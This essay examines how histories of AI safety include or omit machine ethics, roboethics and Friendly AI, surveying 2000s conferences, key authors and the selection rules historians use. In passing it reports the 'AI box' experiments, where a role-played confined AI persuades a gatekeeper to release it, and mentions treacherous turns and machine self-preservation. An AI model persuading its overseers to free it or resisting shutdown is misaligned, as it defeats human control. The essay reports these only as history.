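# How histories of AI safety treat machine ethics and roboethics

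## Machine ethics, roboethics and Friendly AI in the 2000s

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that can follow or apply moral principles in their own behaviour. Philosophers and computer scientists, many of them at North American universities, began meeting under that name in 2005. In the same years, a group of European roboticists took up roboethics, the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. A third group, mostly outside the universities, wrote about Friendly AI, a self-improving AI whose goals are and remain good for humanity.

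People from the third group later wrote most of the early histories of AI safety, which broadly means research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They variously describe the other two groups as forerunners, a parallel effort or naive writers of rules, and some leave them out. How fair these treatments are depends a good deal on who the people involved were and what they thought they were doing.

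### Ethics for machines

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut who specialised in applied ethics, did much of the organising in machine ethics. Others in the field included James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, the philosopher Colin Allen, and Wendell Wallach of Yale's bioethics centre. These researchers published in AI magazines and philosophy journals, and occasionally wrote for a general audience. In *Robot Be Good* (2010), Anderson and Anderson told readers of *Scientific American* that autonomous machines would soon play a big part in their lives and that it was time the machines learned to behave.

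The fullest statement of the field's purpose is Anderson and Anderson's introduction to their 2011 edited volume, *Machine Ethics*. They distinguish ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use machines. In ethics for users, the machine is a tool, and a person is always responsible for using it well. In ethics for machines, the builder gives the machine ethical principles, or a procedure for working through ethical dilemmas, and the machine then makes its own decisions.

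Susan Anderson drew a sharper distinction between two approaches. A designer can follow an ethical principle herself and build limits into the machine that respect it, or she can give the machine the principle, or a way of learning it, so that the machine reasons with it. Anderson considered the second approach the ultimate goal of machine ethics. Several contributors to the volume, among them Bruce McLaren, did not want machines to make ethical decisions at all, so "machine ethics" included people who disagreed about its goal. The name was not settled either. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, listed "robot ethics", "machine ethics" and "computational ethics" as labels for one subject and declined to commit to any of them.

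They hoped to build artificial moral agents, machines whose choices follow moral standards and which people can judge by those standards. In their 2000 paper "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent", Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a Moral Turing Test. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a machine counts as thinking if a questioner cannot tell its typed answers from a person's. The moral version restricts the conversation to morality.

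Such a test leaves aside whether the machine is conscious or has free will, and critics objected to this. Wallach's reply in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), which many in the field shared, was that even if robots may never be true moral decision-makers, someone still has to build moral considerations into them because their choices can hurt people.

### Moor's four kinds of agent

Moor's classification, which ranges from machines that merely have moral effects to beings like adult humans, became the field's common vocabulary. He wrote a popular version of it, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

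An ethical-impact agent is a machine whose work has consequences that matter morally, whether or not anyone designed it with ethics in mind. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey. In Qatar, these robots replaced enslaved young boys, so the robots did some good without having ethics built into them.

An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose makers followed moral principles when they designed its program, and whose behaviour stays within the limits they set. Examples are an airliner's automatic pilot and a cash machine programmed not to cheat the bank or the customer. Moor thought good software engineering already required this much wherever a machine affects human lives.

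An explicit ethical agent does the moral reasoning itself. Moor compared it to a chess program, which represents the position on the board, identifies the legal moves and assesses each by whether it helps towards checkmate. An explicit ethical agent would represent a situation, identify the available actions and use an ethical theory to find the best one. The Andersons had written programs that attempted this for narrow medical questions. Moor agreed with the computer scientist James Gips that building such an agent in earnest would be a fitting grand challenge for computing.

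A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements and has consciousness, intentions and free will, as people ordinarily think an adult human does. Moor asked whether a machine might do well enough with "as if" versions of these qualities. Steve Torrance, a philosopher who spoke at the 2005 symposium, thought it could not. In his view, only organic beings are sentient, and only sentient beings can be subjects of moral concern or appraisal.

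Anderson and Anderson's summary of Moor starts one step lower, with "normative agents", machines that people can assess only by how well they do their job, such as a program that proves theorems. They also record a dispute about the middle of the scale. A neural network that has learned to give the right moral answers from examples has no principle written into it, as an explicit agent would, but no designer fixed its answers in advance either. Susan Anderson responded that Moor had drawn the right distinction but missed why it mattered. She argued that people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify what it does by a principle they find acceptable, in language they understand, so a network that gives the right answers but cannot explain them would not qualify.

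Moor was fairly cautious about the prospects for ethical machines. He argued that people understand ethics and learning poorly, and that an ethical machine would need far more common sense and knowledge of the world than computers then had.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

Wallach and Allen classified ways of making machines moral by where the morality comes from. In a top-down approach, designers begin with a stated theory or set of rules, such as the Ten Commandments, the utilitarian maxim of the greatest good or Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, and work out what a computer would have to do to follow it. In a bottom-up approach, moral behaviour develops without stated rules. The machine may learn by trying different actions and being rewarded for praiseworthy behaviour, or a process modelled on evolution may select the better-behaved systems. Wallach expected theories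 of children's moral development, such as those of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, to suggest further bottom-up methods.

Wallach saw problems with both. Asimov's stories are largely about the Three Laws going wrong, as when a robot gets conflicting orders from two people. The utilitarian calculation is harder than it looks, because the machine would have to know a great deal about the world and human psychology, foresee the effects of each action, and do a tremendous amount of computing. Wallach wrote that the learning algorithms of 2009 were far from matching even what very young children do.

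Wallach and Allen favoured a hybrid system, which has some principles from the start and learns the rest. They had named top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches in the subtitle of a 2005 article with Iva Smit. Wallach also thought that reasoning would need support from "supra-rational" faculties, such as emotions, social skill and a body in an environment. He left open which faculties a machine needs and how to build them. He said much of the field's output had so far been philosophical reflection "peppered with a few experiments".

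### The symposium of 2005

Machine ethics got its name in public at a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of eight in its 2005 Fall Symposium Series. According to AAAI, the series ran from 4 to 6 November in Arlington, Virginia, and Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen cochaired the machine ethics symposium. The organisers wanted the participants to agree on common goals and a research agenda. They also claimed that the idea of autonomous machines with no ethical dimension arguably lies at the root of all fear of machine intelligence.

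The proceedings, which AAAI (2005) issued as technical report FS-05-06, contain nineteen papers and a preface. Going by the titles, eight or nine of them deal with getting a machine to act on, or reason with, a moral theory or set of cases. The Andersons and Armen implemented two theories of right action, and Christopher Cloos proposed a mobile robot that would run on utilitarianism. Thomas Powers wrote on duty-based ethics. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello worked with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, with the idea that a program could check by proof whether an action is allowed. McLaren drew lessons from two earlier computer models of ethical reasoning. Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on moral cases, partly to see how far moral judgement can work without general principles. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki suggested using the statistics of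 common-sense opinion as a safety valve.

Wallach, Allen and Smit presented their account of bottom-up and top-down methods, and Moor gave a general paper on the nature and importance of the field. Torrance, John Sullins and David Calverley asked what moral or legal standing a robot could have, with Calverley writing on the legal status of a nonbiological machine. Duffy, a researcher in social robotics, and G. Joue discussed the paradoxes of that subject. Another paper's title described it as "a critical view" of machine ethics and human ethics. Bringsjord's second paper, *Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us*, was a reply to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had called on researchers to give up dangerous technologies in a magazine essay in 2000. Bringsjord (2008) is the journal version of that paper.

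Reviewers rejected Bill Hibbard's paper on superintelligent machines, and the organisers offered him a poster instead. In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he complained that every paper on implementation except Guarini's relied on logic. This was slightly overstated, since Rzepka and Araki's proposal was statistical, but most of the implementation papers did rely on logic.

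The Arlington meeting has since come to be seen as a founding event. AIhub's *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics* (2021), by a writer who had not been there, traces much of the later work in machine ethics to its discussions. But the same people had met before. In 2002 Smit chaired a workshop in Baden-Baden on ethical decision-making in humans and AI. It continued in later years with Wallach as cochair, and Allen, Torrance and the Andersons all took part at some point. The Arlington meeting gave this existing group a name and a volume of proceedings that others could cite. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) appeared the following summer in a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, as did an article by Moor.

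### Why they thought it necessary

The Andersons' main argument in 2011 is practical. People would like to hand certain jobs to autonomous machines because the work is dangerous or unpleasant, because there are too few people to do it, or because machines would do it better. But nobody would be comfortable with such machines without ethical safeguards, and constant human supervision can't provide them without removing the autonomy that makes the machines useful. Designers can foresee nearly every situation a cash machine will face and decide in advance what it should do. They can't do this for a robot that looks after old people, so the robot itself has to weigh what matters morally when something unexpected comes up.

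The Andersons answered the possible objection that such robots were a long way off by pointing to a demonstration video of a simple robot, already in production, that did little more than set and give reminders. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medicine, has her show the empty pillbox, and lectures her on how important the medicine is. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing indicates that the woman knows. The robot also promises to tell her when her favourite programme begins. When it does, she has guests and sends it away, and it replies, "You don't love me anymore." The Andersons identified paternalism, a breach of privacy and an expectation of love that the machine could not meet. They also noted that nobody could be sure how the robot would handle a promise that conflicted with a more important duty. They concluded that concern about the ethics of autonomous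 machines was already overdue.

The example supports them on timing. It is weaker support for explicit ethical agents, because a thoughtful designer could have removed most of these faults by hand, which is implicit ethics in Moor's sense. The case for a machine that reasons about ethics depends on the step about unforeseen situations, which is a forecast about how capable and independent machines will become. Moor made the same forecast, expecting that growing autonomy would eventually force designers to make the principles explicit.

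Machine ethics also had a scholarly motive. A philosopher who wants a theory to run on a computer has to say exactly what it requires, which may reveal gaps in the theory. The Andersons quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that AI "makes Philosophy honest". They also held that it would be unwise to build machines that act on their own where ethicists disagree about what is right, a limit that the project's critics do not always mention. Susan Anderson preferred to begin with programs that advise people, pointing out that this postpones the question of whether the machine's own interests should count.

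### Roboethics

The roboethicists started from the other half of the Andersons' contrast, the conduct of people. Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, chaired the First International Symposium on Roboethics in Sanremo in January 2004. His paper *The birth of roboethics* (2005) was part of a workshop on the subject at the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation, one of the largest gatherings of robot engineers. The next year the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), which the European Commission funded, published a roadmap of the ethical questions that robotics would raise. The roboethicists met where robot builders met and addressed the builders as a profession with responsibilities.

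People confused machine ethics with roboethics in the 2000s, and still do, because the names are so alike. Peter Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, distinguished three things that "ethics in robotics" might mean: the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. Machine ethics is mainly about the first, and roboethics as its European founders conceived it is about the second. Asaro wanted a robot ethic that dealt with all three together, by treating a robot as one part of a system that also contains people and institutions. He described agency as a continuum from amoral machines to fully autonomous moral agents, along which robots might move gradually.

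Veruggio and the philosopher Keith Abney later made a similar division, using "roboethics" for the branch of applied ethics and "robot ethics" for the code programmed into the machine. Other writers use the two terms interchangeably, so a paper's title alone is not a reliable guide to which group it belongs to.

### Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, a small charity funded by donations, first aimed to hasten the arrival of superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Yudkowsky soon came to think that such a machine could cause human extinction unless someone first solved the problem of its goals. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was his first long treatment of the problem. He and his readers published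 mainly on the institute's website and argued on mailing lists and later on blogs. From 2006 the institute also held public conferences, the Singularity Summits.

His question was narrower than the machine ethicists', since it left out matters such as how a household robot should behave, and it concerned a more distant future. He was thinking about a machine that can rewrite its own program. Its makers have to give it good goals, and those goals have to survive every rewrite, even though the machine may by then be cleverer than they are.

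Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) addressed what goals a Friendly AI should have. By a person's volition he meant what the person wants underneath a possibly mistaken choice. Someone who picks box A because they believe it holds a diamond wants box B, in this sense, if the diamond is in box B. To extrapolate is to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The volition is coherent where these improved wishes agree. Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligent machine should make this calculation for all of humanity, act where the wishes converge and hold back where they diverge. He hoped this would spare the programmers from imposing their own moral opinions on the future. He had no method for carrying out the proposal, which only described an aim.

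The Andersons' definition of machine ethics, read literally, covers this too, since it allows a builder to give the machine a procedure instead of principles. In 2009 Wallach asked whether society could make sure that advanced AI would be "friendly to humans", and suggested that moral propensities should be part of a system's foundations rather than added later. But he expected near-term research to concern machines that already existed or soon would, and he thought that fears of superior robots often reflected a wider distrust of science.

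### A chronology

| Year | Machine ethics | Roboethics | Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Mitchell Waldrop calls for "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* | | |
| 1992 | Peter Danielson publishes *Artificial Morality* | | |
| 2000 | Allen, Varner and Zinser publish "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" | | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute |
| 2001 | | | Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI* |
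| 2002 | Smit chairs the workshop in Baden-Baden | | |
| 2004 | The Andersons and Armen present "Towards Machine Ethics" at an AAAI workshop | Veruggio chairs the first symposium, in Sanremo | Yudkowsky publishes *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* |
| 2005 | AAAI Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics, Arlington | Workshop at the IEEE robotics conference | |
| 2006 | Special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* | EURON publishes its roadmap | First Singularity Summit |
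| 2009 | Wallach and Allen publish *Moral Machines* | | |
| 2011 | The Andersons publish the volume *Machine Ethics* | | |

Wikipedia's article *Machine ethics*, in a version of March 2026, states that Waldrop coined the term in his 1987 essay "A Question of Responsibility". An older version says only that the first use "seems to be" his. The older wording is safer, because the essay proves that the phrase was in print by 1987 but not that nobody had used it earlier. Both versions quote the passage in which Waldrop reasons that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, and that people should therefore think explicitly about what those values are. The people who organised the field dated their own work from much later. The list of projects on the Andersons' website, *Machine Ethics*, begins in 2004 with "Jeremy", a program they named after the utilitarian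 Jeremy Bentham.

By these dates, the Singularity Institute is older than the Sanremo and Arlington symposia and the same age as the "Prolegomena" paper. Machine ethics clearly came first only if its history begins with Waldrop's 1987 essay or Danielson's 1992 book, which appeared when hardly anyone else was working on the subject.

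## The rules histories use to decide what counts as AI safety

Issa Rice and Vipul Naik include Waldrop's 1987 essay in their online *Timeline of AI safety* as the article that introduced the term "machine ethics". Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, left it out of his "AI Risk Bibliography 2012". The lists differ because their compilers used different rules for deciding which past work belongs to AI safety.

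Four rules explain most decisions about what counts as AI safety. The subject rule includes any work on harm that a machine's own behaviour might cause. The stakes rule includes only work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. The lineage rule includes work that later researchers built on, and the label rule includes work whose authors called it safety. Few historians state a rule, and those who do usually mix it with another.

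### Subject, stakes, lineage and label

Most of machine ethics counts as AI safety if a history selects work by its subject. The Andersons, for example, wanted ethical safeguards because they expected care robots to wrong the people they looked after. Roboethics fits less well because it was about the conduct of designers and users, although much of that conduct matters only because robots can do harm.

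*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. This definition is wider than a rule about a machine's own behaviour because it also covers work on bias, misinformation and privacy. It also depends on the researcher's aims, so a philosopher who programs a moral theory only to find the gaps in it would not be doing AI safety. The Andersons would be, because they also had a practical motive.

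People in the field often talk about catastrophes that future systems might cause, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini admit that their definition is at odds with this. They think the field should change its habits. But the definition may be too broad. It would include the work of the engineers who designed Moor's automatic pilot, since they were preventing harm by a machine, and few people would begin a history of AI safety with them.

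The stakes rule avoids that problem, and there is a decent reason for it beyond the size of the loss. The makers of a household robot can watch it fail, correct it and try again, but nobody can count on doing this with a machine that outwits its overseers, so the methods may have to be different. The difficulty is in deciding whether a work must aim to reduce existential risk or only discuss it, since a good deal of sceptical and even cheerful writing discusses it. Rice and Naik have rows for the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children, and for Ray Kurzweil's optimistic books on the singularity.

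A strict stakes rule would also exclude some of the field's own central work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is widely considered a landmark. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office, and it argues that accidents can be discussed productively without extreme scenarios.

Evidence of lineage can come from citations, acknowledgements, or people who moved from one group to the other. This is the most historical of the rules because it concerns what influenced what, but it leaves out people who had the same idea and went unread. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of advanced AI in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Rice and Naik include him in their timeline because he was outside the lineage. They quote a 2013 blog post from Muehlhauser's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which described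 Posner as interesting partly because he seemed to have worked independently of Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Lineage also depends on who counts as a "later researcher". If only people who now work on existential risk count, the history will favour the writers they grew up reading.

The label rule is easy to apply and gives the oddest results. It excludes machine ethicists, who called their subject ethics, but it also excludes Yudkowsky, at least for the 2000s, because he called his subject Friendly AI. Rice and Naik list the change of name from "friendly AI" to "AI safety" and "AI alignment" among the gaps in their timeline, and they found it hard to date because it was gradual. In 2017 Yudkowsky remarked that talk of "Friendly" AI was going out of style where he came from.

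Keyword counts can't show when a field began. Rice and Naik give yearly counts from Google Scholar, where "friendly artificial intelligence" has 463 results for 1980, some twenty years before Yudkowsky used the phrase for his subject. "Artificial intelligence safety" has 7,600 for 2000 and 43,700 for 2020. The counts rise steeply, but the searches must have picked up a great many papers that merely contain the words.

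### Presentism

Presentism is the habit of judging past work by today's categories. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the historian Herbert Butterfield criticized a closely related habit, that of describing the past as progress towards the writer's own opinions.

Rice and Naik's timeline includes *The Adolescence of P-1*, a 1977 novel about an intelligent computer worm, and quotes a description in which the worm develops "convergent instrumental subgoals" and plans a "treacherous turn". Both phrases come from vocabulary that Bostrom made familiar in the 2010s. The description may fit the plot, but a reader could easily conclude that the novelist had a theory of these concepts.

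Anyone who writes a history of AI safety has to start from a present idea of AI safety to know where to look, so some selection by today's interests is unavoidable. This does little damage if the writer says so. It misleads when readers assume that nobody was working on a topic because the history leaves it out, and conclude, for example, that nobody in 2005 was working on how machines ought to behave.

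The label rule is the most likely to leave work out, because a change of vocabulary can exclude a whole literature. The lineage rule invites the error Butterfield had in mind, since it traces the past of groups that grew and omits groups that shrank. The subject rule is the safest of the four, though the historian still has to sort work by harm when some of the writers were mainly interested in moral theory.

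The charge of presentism is harder to make about stakes, because some people were already asking about extinction in the 2000s. Yudkowsky had published on it by 2001, and Hibbard tried to raise superintelligence at the Arlington symposium itself. But the concern belonged to a neighbouring group. Using it to select machine ethics papers, for example by marking down a paper on care robots for ignoring extinction, means judging one group by the purposes of another.

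### Muehlhauser's bibliography of 2012

Muehlhauser compiled his 89-entry list only seven years after Arlington, as a member of the neighbouring group. It leaves out most of the machine ethics literature, except works that discuss existential risk. This is the weaker form of a stakes rule.

The machine ethics titles that qualified include Laszlo Versenyi's "Can Robots Be Moral?" (1974), I. J. Good's "Ethical Machines" (1982) and Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009). They qualify in different ways. Wallach and Allen's book is mostly about near-term machines, though Wallach was also interested in whether advanced AI would be friendly. Good, a British mathematician, had described an "intelligence explosion" in a 1965 paper that nearly every history of superintelligence cites, so he would have a claim to inclusion whatever he wrote in 1982. Versenyi, a philosopher, wrote before machine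 ethics or AI safety existed as a field.

Waldrop's essay is the clearest omission. Its best-known passage is about built-in values, not the end of humanity, so leaving it out is consistent with the rule. The rule also gives no grounds for including the works machine ethicists built their field on, such as the "Prolegomena" of Allen, Varner and Zinser or Moor's classification of ethical agents.

The rule seems to have been applied evenly to Waldrop and to *Moral Machines*, but "discusses" has no threshold. A long book about near-term robots can qualify because a small part of it discusses existential risk, while a short paper only about those robots doesn't. Versenyi's main question, whether a robot could be moral, is very close to the one that Allen and his co-authors took up in 2000. If Versenyi's paper belongs and theirs doesn't, the difference is what he added about danger, and a compiler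 has to decide how much of that is enough. Bringsjord's reply to Bill Joy is another hard case. It came out of the machine ethics symposium, but Joy's essay was partly a warning about extinction, so a reply to it discusses existential risk on any ordinary reading.

The rule also breaks up machine ethics as a field, keeping only the pieces that resemble something else. Someone who knew the field only from the bibliography would find Versenyi, Good, and Wallach and Allen, but would have little idea that they were connected to a symposium, a set of working programs or a debate about what kind of agent a machine could be.

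Muehlhauser was compiling a bibliography of AI risk for an institute that worried about extinction. His method would suit a bibliography of machine ethics poorly, but he told readers what he was leaving out, which most later writers did not do. The list becomes a problem only when people use it as a record of who was thinking about the behaviour of machines before 2012. Muehlhauser knew machine ethics better than the list suggests, and his narrative histories include it alongside Friendly AI.

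### Who was working on AI risk in 2015

A similar choice appears in documents that were not written as histories. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a short overview for donors that the charity evaluator GiveWell published in August 2015, lists five organisations working on the subject. MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute in Boston and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence are all included, and none of them came out of machine ethics.

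The Stanford study was not especially about extinction, so a focus on high stakes doesn't fully explain the list. The format partly explains it, because machine ethicists mostly worked alone or in pairs in philosophy and computer science departments, and a list of organisations with budgets would miss them whatever rule it used to decide what counts as AI safety.

"Machine ethics" appears once in the overview, in a summary of research topics for which the Future of Life Institute had invited proposals. The question under that heading is how an autonomous vehicle should weigh a small chance of injuring a person against the near-certainty of a large material cost. The institute listed the topic under law and ethics, and put verification (proving that a system has certain formal properties), validity, security and control under computer science. Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello's use of proof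 at Arlington, however, was verification in much the same sense.

GiveWell also said that, to its knowledge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were the first to make the main arguments about machines competing with humans for control. Its staff had attended a conference on the topic and talked to leading computer scientists, but their background reading relied on Bostrom and MIRI. They pointed readers to a collection of objections and replies by Muehlhauser, whom GiveWell had by then hired as a research analyst. He had not written the collection as part of that job, and GiveWell said it didn't endorse all of it.

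### A history from 2023

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) give the most orderly account of the field in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, part of a textbook on existential risk. They state at the start that their subject is "AI existential safety", the prevention of risks at least as grave as human extinction.

One history of AI safety divides the story into three periods. It describes the work before about 2000 as mostly speculation. I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could design still better machines, and the novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the singularity and warned that it might mean human extinction. The 2000s brought "a paradigm shift from speculative futurism" to more rigorous reasoning, with tools from decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. The third period begins after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and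 brings money, experiments and many more researchers.

For the 2000s, the chapter mainly discusses Yudkowsky and Bostrom, as stated, and adds Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal-seeking machine would want to preserve itself. It never mentions machine ethics or roboethics, even in its 82 notes. The closest it comes is one sentence that lists Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics with *Frankenstein* and an essay by Samuel Butler as examples of people's old fear that their creations will turn on them.

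The chapter is limited to existential safety, so it can reasonably leave out care robots. Two parts of it are harder to reconcile with that limit. The first is the heading "The beginning of formal work", which covers the 2000s. "Formal" here means decision theory and probability, but the logicians at Arlington were also doing formal work, on the behaviour of machines. They worked in university departments and had published proceedings, while Yudkowsky was posting on his institute's website. The second is the chapter's account of how speculation became "an academic discipline", which gives it some reason to mention these academics.

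The other part is the section on recent benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. Burden and colleagues describe three that test whether a program in a simple simulated world can reach a goal without doing damage along the way. They say these tests help with systems expected soon, such as self-driving cars and robots that work around people. But the Andersons also had robots that work around people in mind. Burden and colleagues would probably answer that the benchmarks also bear on superintelligence, which they do mention, and that the people behind the benchmarks belonged to the AI safety community. The second reason amounts to a change of rule, because the history selects work from the 2000s by its stakes but work from the 2010s more by the community it came from and what it was called.

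The omission also weakens the chapter's treatment of its own subject. The chapter defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so someone has to decide which values. The only answer it gives from the 2000s is Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, and it objects that he never said how much agreement among people would be enough. The Andersons answered the same question in the same period by advising that autonomous machines be kept out of areas where ethicists disagree, though that advice may be useless for a superintelligence.

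The chapter also reads some present-day concerns back into the past. It calls the ideas of Good, Vinge and others the "nascent stirrings of the alignment problem". The phrase is reasonable for Good, who wrote that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to control it. It suits Kurzweil less well, since he expected human-level AI to be a triumph. Still, the chapter is not a simple success story, because it discusses the astronomer Martin Rees, a co-editor of the book who compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, and notes that Yudkowsky considers most of his own work from before 2002 obsolete.

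### The timeline

Rice wrote the first version of the *Timeline of AI safety* and Naik greatly expanded it. They define AI safety broadly, as the field that tries to reduce risks from AI, and publish partial notes on what they included. For the years before 2000, they tried to cover important fiction and scientific speculation fully. From 2000 on, they were more selective and looked for commentary that was notable or that changed the conversation "in specific communities".

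Entries in the early part of the timeline, which starts with the legend of the Golem of Chełm, are chosen mainly by subject, while later choices lean towards lineage. Machine ethics has rows for Waldrop in 1987, for the Arlington symposium, where "the field of machine ethics is delineated", and for *Moral Machines*, dated by its release in October 2008. The philosopher Blay Whitby's 1996 book on the legal and moral side of AI also has a row, because a MIRI blog post mentions it. Roboethics has no row in the 2000s.

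The early part of Rice and Naik's list is less complete than they intended. It omits Versenyi's 1974 article and Good's 1982 paper, which are both in Muehlhauser's bibliography, and Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992). Both lists include *Moral Machines*, but Muehlhauser omits Waldrop, whom Rice and Naik include. These differences give little reason to think that either list was based on a settled idea of what machine ethics was.

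After 2000 the selection plainly follows one community. Three rows record "AI box" experiments, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and each time persuaded a human gatekeeper to release it. There are no rows for the "Prolegomena", the workshop in Baden-Baden, the Sanremo symposium, the Andersons' 2011 volume or the 2006 special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* on machine ethics. The only row for 2006 marks the start of the blog *Overcoming Bias*. That blog later supplied the first material for LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion of AI safety took place, so it clearly belongs in the history of that community.

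Rice and Naik also mention machine ethics in their rows but leave it out of their summary. They describe 2000 to 2012 as the birth of AI safety organisations, closely tied to transhumanism, the movement for using technology to overcome human limits. They name the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Their last reference to machine ethics in the early years is for 2015, where they write that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy approached the problem through safety engineering instead of machine ethics. Theirs is still the fairest of these accounts to machine ethics, because it at least includes the symposium.

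### Critics and outsiders

Critics of the AI safety community are generally no more interested than its members in the people those members leave out, because the critics are writing about the community.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors study how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. They trace effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources), existential risk and AI safety, and examine how these ideas spread through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They state that they will not explore parallel communities in depth. Machine ethics is one such community, so leaving out its history is consistent with the paper's stated scope.

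Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres ask instead how artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, became a dominant goal. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their paper. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly to what people should do now. Gebru and Torres trace the thinking behind the goal to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Machine ethics is not among the seven movements, and most people in that field had little to do with the goal.

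Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* starts earlier, with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, and then draws on work by Ahmed and her co-authors to discuss the present. Wiener also appears in the timeline but not in the 2023 chapter.

Like the insiders, these critics use the lineage rule and trace nearly the same line through transhumanism, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but they judge it more harshly. A reader of both sides could easily mistake their agreement about who matters for independent confirmation, when both started from the same present-day community and worked backwards.

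Writers who want to broaden the field of AI safety are the most likely to include machine ethics. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh object to the assumption that work on AI safety must address existential threats. They argue that this assumption puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and may turn people who doubt extinction forecasts against safety measures in general. Their review of published research found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems.

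Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's evidence supports a wide definition of the present field, but it is less informative about the 2000s. A systematic review starts from search terms and then follows citations outwards, a step called snowballing, and they cite the standard guidelines for both. Searches favour papers with the right label, and snowballing favours papers that the labelled ones cite, so a 2005 paper on a Kantian machine is at a disadvantage in both steps. Their wide definition also extends mainly towards engineering, with references to safety in aviation, hospitals and other complex systems. They do cite "Aligning AI With Shared Human Values", a 2021 paper that tested the moral judgement of language models and presented the work as progress on machine ethics.

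### The rules applied

The table applies the four rules to eight works. Lineage means influence on the people who now call their field AI safety. "Uncertain" means a link is possible, but being on a later list does not prove it. Several entries are judgement calls, especially under stakes, where a work that only touches on existential risk gets "in part". None of the eight works meets all four rules. *Creating Friendly AI* fails on label and *Concrete Problems* largely fails on stakes, although hardly anyone would leave either out of a history of the field.

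| Work | Subject | Stakes | Lineage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's paper on the intelligence explosion (1965) | Yes | In part | Yes | No |
| Waldrop, "A Question of Responsibility" (1987) | Yes | No | Uncertain | No, "machine ethics" |
| Allen, Varner and Zinser, "Prolegomena" (2000) | Yes | No | Uncertain | No |
| Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, "Friendly AI" |
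| Veruggio, *The birth of roboethics* (2005) | In part, through the conduct of people | No | Uncertain | No, "roboethics" |
| Papers of the Arlington symposium (2005) | Most of them | Hardly, except Bringsjord's reply to Joy | Uncertain | No, "machine ethics" |
| Wallach and Allen, *Moral Machines* (2009) | Yes | In part | Uncertain | No |
| Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

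## Machine ethics as a parallel effort

Muehlhauser left most of machine ethics out of his 2012 bibliography but included the field in two short histories he wrote around the same time. In both, he covers early worries about superintelligence, then Friendly AI, and then turns to machine ethics with the word "Meanwhile". People who describe machine ethics as a parallel effort are claiming that machine ethicists and Friendly AI researchers worked on a similar problem in the same years, with little exchange between them.

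Machine ethics has older precursors, but its organised work and that of AI safety took place over almost the same period. It takes longer to judge how similar the two groups' work was and how much exchange there was between them.

### Muehlhauser's histories

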